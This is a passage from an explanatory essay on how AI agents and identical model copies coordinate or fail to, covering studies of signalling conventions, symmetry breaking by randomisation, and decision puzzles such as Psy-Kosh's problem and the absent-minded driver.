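These averages combine very different results from different models. In Cat and Dog, Gemini 3 Pro's programs scored a perfect 10 with one another, because they all used the same code, but −1.6 with other models' programs. Claude Opus 4.5's programs averaged 9.2 when each played itself, but −7.5 when they played one another. The −7.5 comes from only three pairs of programs, but it shows that programs by the same model can adopt opposite codes.

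Many programs chose a code by alphabetical order or something like it. Cat comes before dog, so if "on" comes before "off", "on" means cat. Others treated the light as a binary digit, with "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, which makes "off" mean cat. In German, the alphabetical rule would pair the signals differently, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

The same habit worked in the symmetric version of Tiny Hanabi, a small card game. Almost every program matched action A with card 1 and action C with card 2, and scored nearly 10. A method that avoids conventions by ignoring labels, such as other-play, would have scored 8. The labels gave the models a good focal point in this game because only one ordering seemed obvious.

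Labels can also interfere with coordination when the payoffs alone single out one choice. In another game, one lever was worth 1.01 points, slightly more than the rest, but a big red arrow pointed to a different lever. Claude Opus 4.5's programs chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro's reliably chose the one worth more. Either rule would have worked well enough if all the programs had followed it.

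### A written rule against arbitrary codes

Hayler and colleagues propose a remedy they call a coordination-friendly definition, a short statement of principles that developers agree to include in every agent's prompt. Their handwritten version tells an agent to avoid any action that assumes an arbitrary convention. The agent should do something else if a different but equivalent code could replace the one it has in mind, or if the players could swap the roles it has assigned them.

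In Cat and Dog, this rule forbids signalling, so the best remaining option is to remove the wall. With the rule, every pairing of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored exactly 5 in every game. When the researchers instead gave the models examples of good play in other games, some pairings still averaged −1. The written rule lowered the failure rate in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2.

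The rule does harm when players have time to develop a convention. In the ten-round version of Cat and Dog, a pair can try a code in the first round and learn from the result. If Bob misreads the code at first and only he changes his reading, they lose 10 points once and can earn 10 in each of the other nine rounds. Their expected total is 90 points, halfway between 100 and 80. With the rule in their prompts, both models chose the safe option every time and scored 50. Without it, Grok 4.1 Fast had averaged 95.8 and GPT-5.2 had averaged 82.7. The researchers accept these lower scores because they consider excessive caution less dangerous than codes that fail badly.

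The rule had much less effect on programs written in one attempt. It raised cross-play scores in Cat and Dog to about 4.5, but scores in most other games improved little. A model searching for a better rule found one about two-thirds shorter. This rule has agents prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations by the partner, and it improved Grok 4.1 Fast's play more than the handwritten rule did.

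For agents from different developers, the rule replaces many possible agreements with one. A developer who runs every copy and knows the game in advance can simply state in the prompt that "on" means cat, and the copies can then earn 10.

### Programs that models test and revise

On 30 November 2026, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues reported much better results in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*. They gave newer models standard coding tools and up to two hours to write a program to play a cooperative game. A model could test its program by having it play with copies of itself, study what went wrong, and revise it. Each run started in a fresh workspace with a differently worded prompt, and no run had access to another's work. The finished program then played the games without any help from the model.

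Their main tests used Overcooked V2, a cooking game in which some players cannot see the recipe, and Yokai, a cooperative card game that depends on memory. In Overcooked V2, a correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. The table compares agents trained by other-play with programs written by two of the newest models. The first number is the self-play score, and the second is the cross-play score between independent runs of the same method or model.

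| Game | Other-play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked V2, with a recipe button | 122 / 4 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Overcooked V2, signals learned in play, small kitchen | 121 / −3 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Overcooked V2, signals learned in play, wide kitchen | 175 / −11 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |
| Yokai, nine cards, perfect memory | 6.6 / 4.8 | 7.5 / 7.3 | 7.0 / 7.0 |

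Programs written by different models also worked together. Across the Overcooked V2 and Yokai settings in the main comparison, these pairs beat the best cross-play scores of earlier methods, and the strongest pair was GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

In the kitchen with the button, pressing the button shows the recipe to the other cook but deducts 5 points, much like removing the wall in Cat and Dog. One GPT-6 Astra program pressed it when a new batch was due or when the other cook began adding the wrong ingredient. The programs could therefore communicate without a private code.

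In the kitchens without a button, the players had to work out a code during the game. In one GPT-6 Astra program, the cook who knew the recipe placed a marker on a counter and watched which ingredient the other cook added. The informed cook reused markers that had led to the right ingredient and tried another if nothing happened. If the markers changed after cooking had started, the uninformed cook could infer that it was making the wrong dish. Reusing markers that had worked is close to Lewis's account of precedent, with the precedents set within a single game.

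Prior knowledge of the games probably helped some models, but it does not seem to explain the results. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six Overcooked V2 kitchens, yet its programs beat every earlier method in cross-play. In two kitchens that the researchers designed, its programs scored 74 and 81 in self-play and 66 and 77 in cross-play.

### Explaining the difference

Chirra and colleagues attribute the improvement to stronger models and to the chance to test and revise. To separate these effects, they also had three models write programs in a single attempt, as in the earlier study. GPT-6 Astra's untested programs still beat the best earlier training method in nine of ten settings, so model strength matters. Revision helped too. Revised programs scored higher in cross-play than the first submitted versions in all 30 comparisons, and higher than single-attempt programs in 25. In one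 kitchen, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88 with a single attempt and 174 after revision. Weaker models did much worse. In the small kitchen where players had to learn signals, GPT-5.6 Luna's revised programs scored only 8.

But newer models do not reliably solve the older problem. Hayler and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol as Alice in Cat and Dog, where it chose its own moves and could not test them. Even at its highest reasoning setting, it removed the wall only 11% of the time. Yet the same model's revised programs scored 155 in cross-play in the small kitchen where players had to learn signals. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at its lowest reasoning setting but did so 74% of the time at its highest. GPT-5 mini, by contrast, scored worse when it reasoned for longer, because it more often assumed a convention that did not exist.

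Differences between the games may explain much of the contrast. Cat and Dog gives players one signal and one guess, so they find out only after the game ends that their codes differ. Overcooked V2 lasts hundreds of steps, so a cook can recover from a wrong dish. Success in Overcooked V2 shows that programs can build a convention from feedback, but not that their authors would recognise when a convention is missing and no feedback will come.

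The instructions also differed. The newer study prompted models not to assume that partners shared their communication conventions, and to avoid private conventions that work only when both sides run the same program. Hayler and colleagues had to add a similar written rule to get safe play. When Chirra and colleagues instead asked for the highest self-play score, stronger models produced programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. More capable models seem to be better at whichever kind of play they optimize for.

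An explicit agreement still helps the strongest models. In Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 14.9 when paired with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players. When the model was given a written description of those conventions, its programs averaged 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with itself. The best agents trained by standard methods in the comparison scored 24.4 with separately trained agents of the same kind, but only 4.4 with the bot.

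## Identical copies that must act differently

Reasoning alike helps copies settle on the same convention, but it hinders them when they need to do different things. For example, two instances that should split the work of writing a parser and a set of tests may both write the parser. In game theory, an anti-coordination game is one that players win only by choosing differently. In the simplest one, the XOR game, two players each choose A or B, and both score 1 if their choices differ. The name comes from "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

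| | Second chooses A | Second chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| First chooses A | 0 | 1 |
| First chooses B | 1 | 0 |

A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. If both players are copies of such a program and receive the same input, they make the same choice and score 0. Better reasoning cannot help, because any argument that leads one copy to choose A also leads the other to choose A.

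The copies do better if they choose at random. If each chooses A with probability p, independently of the other, their choices differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This is highest when p is one half, and even then they succeed only half the time.

### More copies and more tasks

Suppose N copies each pick one of K tasks, where K is at least N, and succeed only if they all pick different ones. They cannot see one another's picks, and they all use the same probabilities. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove that the copies are most likely to succeed when each is equally likely to pick any task.

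To find their chance of success, consider the copies one at a time. The first cannot collide with anyone. The second avoids the first copy's task with probability 1 − 1/K, the third avoids both earlier picks with probability 1 − 2/K, and so on. The chance that nobody collides is the product:

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K)

The chance falls quickly when there are only as many tasks as copies.

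| Copies and tasks | Calculation | Best chance of no collision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2/3 × 1/3 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 4/5 × 3/5 × 2/5 × 1/5 | 0.04 |

Spare tasks make collisions rarer. Two copies choosing among eight tasks avoid each other with probability 7/8.

Copies of a language model usually do worse than this, because they favour some options over others. In Anthropic's game-building run, 18 of 30 agents chose the same branch name. Two agents drawn at random from that run would have matched at least 35% of the time, slightly more often than if the agents had chosen evenly among three names.

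Anthropic saw the same conformity elsewhere. In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked a group of agents each to build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two coding agents that shared notes and results yet built the same two features twice within 13 minutes. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different contexts and will not all be Claude.

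### Why messages alone are not enough

Talking doesn't help copies act differently if they remain identical while they talk. In 1980, the computer scientist Dana Angluin proved this for processors that form a ring, pass messages to their neighbours and have to choose a leader. The processors are anonymous, which means they run the same deterministic program and have no names or numbers to tell them apart. Choosing a leader is an anti-coordination problem because exactly one processor must become the leader. Angluin showed that no program can guarantee this, whatever the size of the ring.

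Fokkink, in *Leader Election for Anonymous Networks*, bases the proof on the symmetry of the ring:

1. All the processors start in the same state.
2. Each receives the same message and runs the same program, so each moves to the same new state and sends the same message on.
3. The processors are still identical, so the same argument applies to every later step.
4. If one processor ever declares itself leader, they all do.

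In a real network, delays may cause the processors to act differently, but the program cannot rely on this because the messages may also arrive at the same time. Two instances of a language model would face the same problem if they had identical contexts and no random sampling. Each would write "I'll take the parser, you take the tests", notice the clash, and send the same revised proposal.

Anything that distinguishes the processors removes the obstacle. If each has its own number, they can follow the rule that the one with the highest number leads, as Itai and Rodeh note in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*. Agreed roles also work, because one rule can then give "Dev1" and "Dev2" different tasks. An asymmetrical network layout can also be enough, according to Blanchard and Guerraoui in *On The Smallest Grain of Salt to Get a Unique Identity*.

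Identical processors can also use random choices to pick a leader. In a method that Itai and Rodeh describe for a ring whose size the processors know, each of the a processors still in contention becomes a candidate with probability 1/a. The candidates send tokens around the ring so that every processor can count the candidates. If there is only one, it becomes the leader. If there are several, only they go on to the next round, and if there are none, the same processors try again. This takes about 2.44 rounds on average in any large ring.

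Unlabelled copies should each draw a random number privately, exchange the results, and then follow a common rule, such as giving task A to the copy with the lowest number. They must draw separately because a single random number seen by every copy does not break the symmetry, as Zhang, Combes and Yang (2026) point out in *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels*.

In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) calculate how well such an exchange can work. If each copy sends k random bits, the copies' best chance of avoiding a collision is the chance that all their strings differ. This is the earlier product with K = 2^k, the number of possible strings. With ten bits each, five copies draw different strings 99% of the time and can then divide five tasks without a collision. If they picked tasks directly at random, they would succeed 4%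 of the time.

Copies that cannot send messages can still separate by trial and error if they notice when they collide. In the simplest method, "musical chairs", each copy picks a task at random, keeps it if no other copy picked it, and otherwise picks again. With two copies and two tasks, the chance that they are still colliding halves with each round and is below one in a thousand after ten. Zhang and colleagues prove that no other shared strategy makes the chance of failure shrink faster in this case.

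### Agents that rank themselves at random

Patil and colleagues also built the exchange of random numbers into reinforcement learning agents. These were not language models, and all the agents in a team shared one policy. At every step, each agent drew a random number between 0 and 1, sent it to the others, and then ignored every teammate with a lower number. The agents therefore had different views of the team, so the same policy could give them different actions.

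In the XOR game, six other training methods produced agents that succeeded half the time if they sampled their actions, and never if each took its most probable action. With three agents and three actions, sampling succeeded 22% of the time. Both sampling rates match the limits in the table above. Agents with random ranking succeeded every time in both games. So did agents that acted in turn, but someone has to fix their order beforehand. When the researchers removed the ranking or replaced it with ordinary noise, the success rate fell to the same limits.

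The ranking also has limits. Agents that had trained in pairs with three actions never succeeded in a team of three. With five agents, training failed altogether because random play earned a reward only 4% of the time, which gave the agents too few successes to learn from. Ranking was unnecessary in a foraging game where food reappeared in random places, since the agents' different surroundings already distinguished them.

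Results were more mixed in a simplified version of the combat game StarCraft. Agents with ranking won 83% of battles in the scenario they had trained on, compared with 100% for agents without it. In a larger battle that neither group had seen, agents with ranking won about half the time, while agents without it never won.

### Strategies that no copy can improve alone

Copies of one program often have to share a single strategy. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, examine how stable the best shared strategy is. In their example, two self-driving taxis can serve two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The taxis score 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they go to the same one, which are the payoffs of the parser-and-tests game. If they choose the work group with probabilities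 p and q, their average score is:

1 + p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

If both taxis must use the same probability, their best strategy is for each to toss a fair coin, which gives an expected payoff of 1.5. As in the parser-and-tests game, this strategy is also a Nash equilibrium.

Emmons and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call a shared strategy locally optimal if no small change that all the copies make together would raise the payoff. In a common-payoff game, every locally optimal shared strategy is a Nash equilibrium. The proof works by contradiction:

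1. Suppose one copy could raise the payoff by switching to some action a.
2. Let every copy shift a tiny probability ε towards a.
3. The chance that this changes exactly one copy's action is roughly proportional to ε, while the chance that it changes two or more is roughly proportional to ε². If ε is small enough, almost all the effect comes from single changes.
4. A single change raises the average payoff, by the first step. The small shared shift therefore raises it too, so the strategy was not locally optimal.

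A developer who has trained a shared strategy to this point cannot improve the team by retraining one copy alone, but changing two copies in opposite directions may still help. If one taxi raises its probability to 0.6 and the other lowers its probability to 0.4, the score rises to 1.52, and it reaches 2 if they continue to 1 and 0.

Emmons and colleagues prove that, apart from some special cases, players who share a locally optimal strategy can do better by making small changes in different directions exactly when that strategy involves randomising. They then generated games with random payoffs for two to five players, each with two to five actions. The best shared strategy they found involved randomising in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the size of the game.

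Sometimes copies should not attempt the outcome that requires them to differ. Suppose ten robots score 1 if they all do a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one does b and the rest do c, and 0 otherwise. If they share a strategy and each randomises between b and c, they produce the right split at most 39% of the time, so they should all do a.

The theorem also holds approximately when payoffs are nearly equal, meaning that no agent can gain much by changing its strategy alone. But agents that keep pursuing small gains can still do serious harm, as in Conitzer and Oesterheld's service game.

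### Language models paired with their own copies

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models coordinate with copies of themselves without messages or earlier rounds. They ran about 53,000 games with two commercial models (Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna) and eleven open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

In the two-player games, each instance saw a payoff table with two to ten actions and assigned a probability to each action. The researchers told each instance in its prompt that the other player was the same model and that it should maximise its own reward. They rotated the action labels so that a habit of picking the first option would not look like coordination.

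A score of 0 means the pair did as well as the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. A score of 1 is the best possible outcome and −1 the worst. In the XOR game, players who each tossed a coin would average 0, and a pair that always chose the same action would score −1.

Many open-weight models did well in games that reward copies for making the same choice. Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in public goods games and in stag hunts, where players do best by cooperating together but do badly by cooperating alone. But several open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5 in anti-coordination games, which reward different choices. In the XOR game, such a score would mean that the copies chose differently less than a quarter of the time, whereas coin tosses would differ half the time. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller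 ones.

The two commercial models did well. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best outcome in five of the seven kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four, including anti-coordination, and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three.

Instances with identical prompts could not average above 0 in the XOR game, because their best shared strategy is to toss coins, which averages 0. A high anti-coordination score therefore suggests that the instances used some difference between their prompts. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the players had no index to break the tie, but they also report querying the instances as "Players 1 and 2", and those labels may have served as an index.

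The researchers then tested teams of two or three interchangeable agents, with two teams in each game. They left out the commercial models because of cost. With two actions, eight of the eleven open-weight models scored below 0 in three of the six kinds of game. With three actions, nearly every score was below 0 and the highest was 0.24. The tests do not show whether stronger models would also do worse in teams.

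*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) also found large differences between models. Its agents settled 8,511 conflicts, nearly all over which agent should pursue which goal. With each of seven models, teams finished an average of 0.28 to 2.76 steps sooner than under a fixed rule based on the agents' index numbers. Teams running either of two Llama models were still slower than a simple program that used no language model.

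### Predicting a copy

An agent that expects to collide with its copy might try to predict the copy's choice and pick something else. Yuan and colleagues tested this on DivvyBench, a set of tasks in which two agents have ten steps to clear eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table. The agents choose at the same time and cannot send messages. In one setting, they clear targets only when they pick different ones. In another, both must pick the same target in the same step. A third setting mixes the two.

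The agents were instances of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Their prompts were identical except for a line that called one "Leader" and the other "Follower". The agents played 150 episodes per setting with each method, and an episode counted as a success only if they cleared every target. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | Agents must split up | Agents must match | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
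| Reason about the scene, then act | 40.7 | 96.7 | 56.7 | 64.7 |
| Predict the other agent | 72.7 | 86.7 | 54.0 | 71.1 |
| Avoid arbitrary conventions | 57.3 | 66.7 | 36.0 | 53.3 |
| Work out a division of labour | 99.3 | 100 | 99.3 | 99.6 |

Predicting each other's choices helped the agents split up but made them worse at matching. Their predictions were right more than 90% of the time when they had to match, but only about 30% of the time when they had to split up, which is when they needed them most. For example, if two agents both notice the red ball first, each predicts that the other will take it and picks the blue one instead, so both predictions are wrong and both agents pick blue.

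In the method that succeeded, which Yuan and colleagues call Theory of Scene, each agent first considers whether the scene or the roles already determine who does what, and whether each target needs both agents, only one, or a series of steps. It then works out a division of labour for the whole team and does its own part, which is close to team reasoning. For example, both agents can list the balls in the same order. If a ball needs both of them, they both take the first on the list, and if they must split up, the leader takes the first and the follower the second.

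Hayler and colleagues' rule against arbitrary conventions did poorly here because the agents have to divide the work arbitrarily to succeed. Nothing about the task makes it right for the leader to take the first ball, but the agents get the work done if both assume the leader will take it.

The successful method depended on giving the agents different labels. When both agents had the same description and always gave their most probable answer, they succeeded in only 0.7% of the episodes that required them to split up. Calling them "A0" and "A1" raised this to 92.7%, and calling them "Leader" and "Follower" raised it to 100%. When the labels were identical and the model sampled its answers more randomly, the agents still succeeded only 11% to 13% of the time.

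Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that randomness can never replace a distinction between the agents seems too strong. Clearing eight targets takes four steps if the agents never collide, which leaves six to spare. By the collision formula, two agents that picked evenly among the remaining targets would finish within the limit about 98% of the time. The low success rates show how uneven the model's choices were, even with more random sampling. Picking evenly would not help when the agents have to match, though, because two agents would pick the same one of eight targets only one time in eight.

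Differences in what the agents see have a similar effect. When one agent saw the targets in reverse order, agents that simply reasoned and acted succeeded at splitting up 94.7% of the time but never at matching. Agents that worked out a division of labour still matched in 93.3% of episodes, often by sorting the targets by name.

### Giving each copy a die

Language models are poor at choosing randomly unaided. In *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, Wang (2026) asked four models to choose at random between two equally good options. They either kept giving the same answer or favoured a particular label. In a related test that called for a random choice, one reply included the sentence "I have no random number generator here".

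Wang then offered the models a tool that picked an option at random, using weights the model set. In the test, each agent on a grid had six neighbours and one of three roles, and the goal was for no two neighbours to share a role. Each agent saw only its own role and its neighbours'. An agent can get stuck when it clashes with one neighbour but would clash with two or three if it changed roles.

In that position, Claude Opus 5.5 left its role after a weighted roll in 21 of 96 trials. GPT-6.2 Astra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost never did. When Wang asked for its reasons, Claude gave a symmetry argument in every reply where it chose to leave: the clashing neighbour sees the same situation, so if both stay, the conflict remains.

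On a grid of 81 agents, copies of Claude removed every conflict in both runs, after 22 and 34 rounds. Copies of the other three models, starting from the same position as in the first run, still had 17 to 22 conflicts after 40 rounds. The die let the agents leave an arrangement that no single change could improve, which Parfit called a lower peak. It was not breaking ties between neighbours, because neighbours on this grid never moved at the same time.

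Wang's traffic task comes closer to the XOR game. Twelve agents moved around a three-lane ring, six in each direction, and two that met head-on could pass only if they moved differently. Without the die, a blocked copy of GPT-6.2 Astra that faced the same situation again changed its answer about one time in twenty. When two Astra copies met and saw different surroundings, they passed in about a fifth of cases without the die and about half with it. Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 already changed their answers about every other time, and the die slowed them down. They formed one-way lanes in every run, but the lanes settled at rounds 72 and 76 with the die, compared with 49 and 62 without it.

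## Acting on information the other copies lack

Copies that see different things can use the differences to divide up their work, but the differences can also mislead them, because each copy may act on something the others don't know. A comment on the post *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* gives an example. Someone on the way to meet a friend at a pizzeria notices a better-looking one two blocks away. They should still go to the first, because the friend doesn't know about the second and the two would rather eat together than apart. In other cases it is much less obvious that an agent should ignore what it has learned, and a careful calculation can lead to the wrong choice.

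### Psy-Kosh's problem

The post restates a puzzle by Psy-Kosh, a commenter on the forum LessWrong. Ten people want to raise as much money as possible for a charity. They go into separate rooms, and a donor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the donor picks one of them at random to be a "decider". If it lands tails, the donor picks nine. Each person learns whether they are a decider but learns nothing about the others. Every decider then says "yea" or "nay", and the donor pays the charity as follows:

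| | All deciders say "yea" | All deciders say "nay" | Deciders disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads (one decider) | $100 | $700 | cannot happen |
| Tails (nine deciders) | $1,000 | $700 | $0 |

If the ten people agree beforehand to say "yea", the charity can expect 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 100 = $550. If they agree to say "nay", it gets $700 for certain, so they should agree on "nay".

Now suppose that one of them, Ann, learns that she is a decider. She had a nine-in-ten chance of being one after tails and a one-in-ten chance after heads. The two sides of the coin were equally likely, so she should now be 90% confident that it landed tails. She works out the expected donation again:

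- "yea" yields 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910;
- "nay" still yields $700.

"Yea" now looks better by $210. But every decider can do the same calculation from the same evidence, whichever way the coin fell. If they all act on that evidence, the charity gets $1,000 after tails and $100 after heads. The average is $550, which is $150 less than if they had all ignored it.

Ann's arithmetic is correct for the cases in which she is a decider. There are twenty equally likely cases: ten after heads, one for each possible decider, and ten after tails, one for each person who might be left out. Ann is a decider in one of the heads cases and nine of the tails cases. If deciders always say "yea", the average donation is $910 in those ten cases and $190 in the other ten, so the overall average is $550. Ann doesn't answer in the ten cases with the lower average. Someone else does, and that person also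 calculates an average of $910.

The news would be useful to someone who could act whichever way it turned out. One commenter imagines an outside observer who checks whether a particular person is a decider and then chooses for the whole group. The observer should say "yea" if the person is a decider, for an average of $910, and "nay" otherwise, for $700. This averages $805 overall, more than the $700 the group can get without the news.

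### Competing diagnoses

Psy-Kosh was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Outlawing Anthropics*, which describes a similar problem with copies. An experimenter makes twenty copies of a person. Depending on an unknown digit of pi, either 18 wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms, or the reverse. If all the copies in green rooms say yes, the experimenter gives $1 to each copy in a green room and takes $3 from each copy in a red one. To a copy that cares about all twenty and has just woken in a green room, the deal seems worth 0.9 × (18 − 6) + 0.1 × (2 − 54) = $5.60. Before the experiment, it was worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × (−52) = −$20.

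Yudkowsky suggested that updating might be the mistake. An agent that foresaw this conflict would rewrite itself to keep its probabilities unchanged when it learned which room it was in. He was uneasy about this because an agent that refuses to learn from facts about its own existence seems unable to reject the idea that it is a "Boltzmann brain", a mind formed moments ago by random fluctuations.

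Psy-Kosh replied in the comment *Actually… how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?* that the problem does not depend on copying, because twenty ordinary people could face the same payoffs after drawing marbles from a bucket that holds either 18 green and 2 red or 2 green and 18 red. If Yudkowsky's argument rules out updating for copies, it also rules out updating for people who have looked at a marble.

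A commenter on the later post defends the no-update view by treating the deciders as one body. Someone is always a decider, so that body learns nothing from being told that it is deciding. It should still consider heads and tails equally likely, which makes "nay" the better answer.

Another diagnosis leaves the update alone and blames the way Ann takes credit for the donation. After tails, nine people produce the $1,000 together, so she should count only a ninth of it as her own. In conversation with Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested dividing responsibility in this way. Applied to Ann, the calculation becomes:

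- "yea": 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110;
- "nay": 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = $140.

These are the original $550 and $700 divided by five, the average number of deciders. This happens because a given person is n times as likely to be among n deciders as to be the only one, and dividing the credit by n cancels this exactly. Dividing responsibility therefore always ranks shared policies in the order they had before the coin toss. It gives the right answer here, though Yudkowsky's first reaction to the idea was distaste.

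Ann can also treat the other deciders' answers as fixed, as players do in standard game theory. If she expects the others to say "nay", saying "yea" raises money only when she is the sole decider, so "yea" is worth 0.1 × 100 = $10 and "nay" is worth $700. If she expects them to say "yea", then "yea" is worth $910 and "nay" is worth 0.1 × 700 = $70. Both unanimous answers are therefore Nash equilibria, even for people who have updated. Unanimous "yea" is the worse equilibrium, like the case in which neither Whiff nor Poof pushes the button.

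The best joint policy in a common-payoff game is always an equilibrium, so *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* proposes that each player can adopt that policy without assuming that the others reason the same way. A commenter objected that "nay" is not the best answer if everyone else has settled on "yea".

Ann's comparison of $910 with $700 therefore depends on two assumptions, that tails is 90% likely and that the other deciders will say whatever she says. Each can be reasonable on its own, but using both counts the other eight deciders twice, first as evidence that the coin landed tails and then as people whose answers will match Ann's. Copies of one program are especially prone to this mistake because the second assumption is roughly true of them.

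The first assumption seems sound if the donor also offers each decider a private bet on the coin. Over the twenty equally likely cases, deciders would place 100 bets, and the coin would have landed tails in 90 of them. Anyone who still treated heads and tails as equally likely would lose money. Psy-Kosh similarly held that someone who draws a green marble should change their probabilities, although the best choice under the payoff rules may be the one they would have made without doing so.

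The agents may be able to act without settling the dispute over probabilities. Stuart Armstrong argues in a technical report on anthropic decision theory that a few principles are enough to solve many such problems once the decision is fully specified. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* concerns evidential decision theory, which judges an act by the outcomes it is evidence for and would therefore let Ann treat her answer as a sign of the others' answers. The post instead argues that a rule for updating should be judged by whether it makes sense as a rule about evidence, and that poor results in combination with one decision theory are not enough to refute it.

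This disagreement has little practical effect for a developer of copies. Every decider should say "nay" under updateless reasoning, which means choosing the policy that was best before any observation, and also under updating with divided responsibility. Copies that update while holding the others' answers fixed end up at whichever equilibrium they expect.

### The absent-minded driver

A single agent can run into the same difficulty if it forgets what it has done. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the example of an absent-minded driver on a motorway with two exits that look identical. When he reaches one, he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second gets him home and is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1.

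Since he can't tell the exits apart, he has to follow the same rule at both. Always leaving gives him 0, because he takes the first exit. Always continuing gives him 1. He can do better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability p at each exit, then:

- he leaves at the first exit with probability 1 − p and gets 0;
- he leaves at the second with probability p(1 − p) and gets 4;
- he passes both with probability p² and gets 1.

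His expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², or 4p − 3p². It is highest where its slope, 4 − 6p, is zero. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* calculates that he should continue with probability p = 2/3, for an expected payoff of 4/3.

The apparent paradox arises once he is on the road. Suppose he considered only the two rules that do not involve chance and planned always to continue. When he reaches an exit, he reasons that it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, more than the 1 he would get by continuing. He has learned nothing he did not expect, and his preferences have not changed, yet he wants to drop his plan. If he reasons this way at every exit, he leaves at the first and gets 0.

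Randomising does not remove the puzzle. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three. On arriving at an exit, he should therefore think it is the first with probability 1/(1 + 2/3), or 0.6. Suppose he now reconsiders the probability of continuing, calls the new value q, and assumes that he will use q at both exits. From the first exit he expects 4q − 3q², and from the second he expects 4 − 3q. The weighted average is:

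0.6(4q − 3q²) + 0.4(4 − 3q) = 1.6 + 1.2q − 1.8q²

This is highest at q = 1/3, so he wants to continue half as often as he planned. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 from the start gets 4/3 − 3/9 = 1 on average, which is less than the 4/3 he would get from the original plan.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that there is no paradox or inconsistency. The considerations do differ between the planning stage and the moment of action, but at each exit the driver controls only what he does there. He should treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed. Suppose he will continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit:

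- leaving now is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6;
- continuing now is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, because a driver who passes the first exit can expect 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2 at the second.

The two are equal, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. *The Forgetful Passenger*, by the same authors, contrasts him with a traveller whose best choice changes along the way, and repeats that the driver's best plan is still best when he acts.

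Their reply corrects the error that Ann made. The driver who switched to 1/3 updated on where he might be and also credited himself with the choices at both exits. His two choices are like the two taxis that share a strategy, because changing only one of them cannot improve on the best shared plan. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein replied to their critics that they had originally aimed to expose problems in the standard way of modelling such decisions. The numbers do not settle that issue, because they depend on whether a person choosing now controls one act or a whole plan.

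### The unilateralist's curse

Ann and the driver both knew the odds exactly. Agents that have to estimate whether an action is a good idea face a different problem, which *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several agents can take an action that affects them all. In one of the paper's examples, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

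The scientists all want what is best for the public, and the problem arises even if none of them is biased in favour of publishing. Each makes an honest estimate of the value of publishing, but some estimates are too high and others too low, and the highest one determines what happens. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction in which bidders estimate an item's value independently. The winner tends to pay too much because the winning bid usually comes from someone who has overestimated the item's value.

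Suppose an action would do harm, and each of N agents wrongly favours it with probability p. If their errors are independent, the chance that nobody acts is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.1, the danger grows quickly with the size of the group.

| Agents able to act | Chance that at least one acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
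| 20 | 88% |

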